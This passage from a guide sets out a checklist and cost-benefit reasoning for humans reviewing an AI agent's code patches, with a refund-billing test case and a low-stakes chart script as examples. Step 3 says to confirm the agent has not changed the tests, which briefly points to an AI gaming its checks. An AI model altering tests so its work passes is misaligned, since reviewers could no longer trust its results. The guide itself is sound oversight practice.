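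| 2. Look at the shop's records and write test cases before requesting the code | 7 minutes | – |
| 3. Confirm that the agent hasn't changed the tests and that they pass | 1 minute | – |
| 4. Have a colleague review the patch and record findings before seeing the AI's comments | 12 minutes | – |
| 5. Open the AI's comments and settle any open questions by running the code | 5 minutes | – |
| 6. Compare the output with something already known | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
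| 7. Record the evidence and the name of the person approving the patch | 1 minute | – |
| Total | 30 minutes | 1 minute |

In step 2, the developer opens the records of a few real customers instead of relying on memory. One customer returned a $25 item and owes $40. The developer turns this case into a test and adds another for a customer who bought something on the last day of the month. If the agent's function gives $90 for the first customer, the test fails, and the agent has to fix the function before anyone reviews it.

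In step 4, the colleague might ask what happens when a customer returns an item in the month after buying it. The AI's comments don't mention this, but the colleague keeps the question on the list and has the function run on such a case in step 5. In step 6, the colleague compares a few totals with bills the shop has already checked by hand. The colleague then approves the patch and records the $40 bill as evidence that refunds reduce the total.

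At $30 for twenty minutes, the whole procedure costs $45. The defects that remain after Opus approves a patch at high effort would cost the shop about $98 on average, so the procedure is worth its cost if it catches at least 46% of them. That seems achievable but isn't certain, since the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects without these safeguards. If the colleague also loses 20 minutes to the interruption, the cost rises to $75 and the procedure would have to catch 77%. It would therefore be better for the colleague to do the review between other tasks, or for the developer to ask for it only on patches that could do more harm. If a defect would do $20,000 of harm, the procedure would have to catch only about 19%, even with the interruption.

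For the chart script, the developer first makes sure that nobody will use the numbers for anything important, then checks whether the chart's total is close to what they expected. With a 4% chance of a $50 mistake, even a perfect check would save only $2 on average, so more than about 80 seconds of checking would cost more than it could save. If someone later wants to put the chart in the shop's accounts, the script is no longer trivial and needs a proper review.
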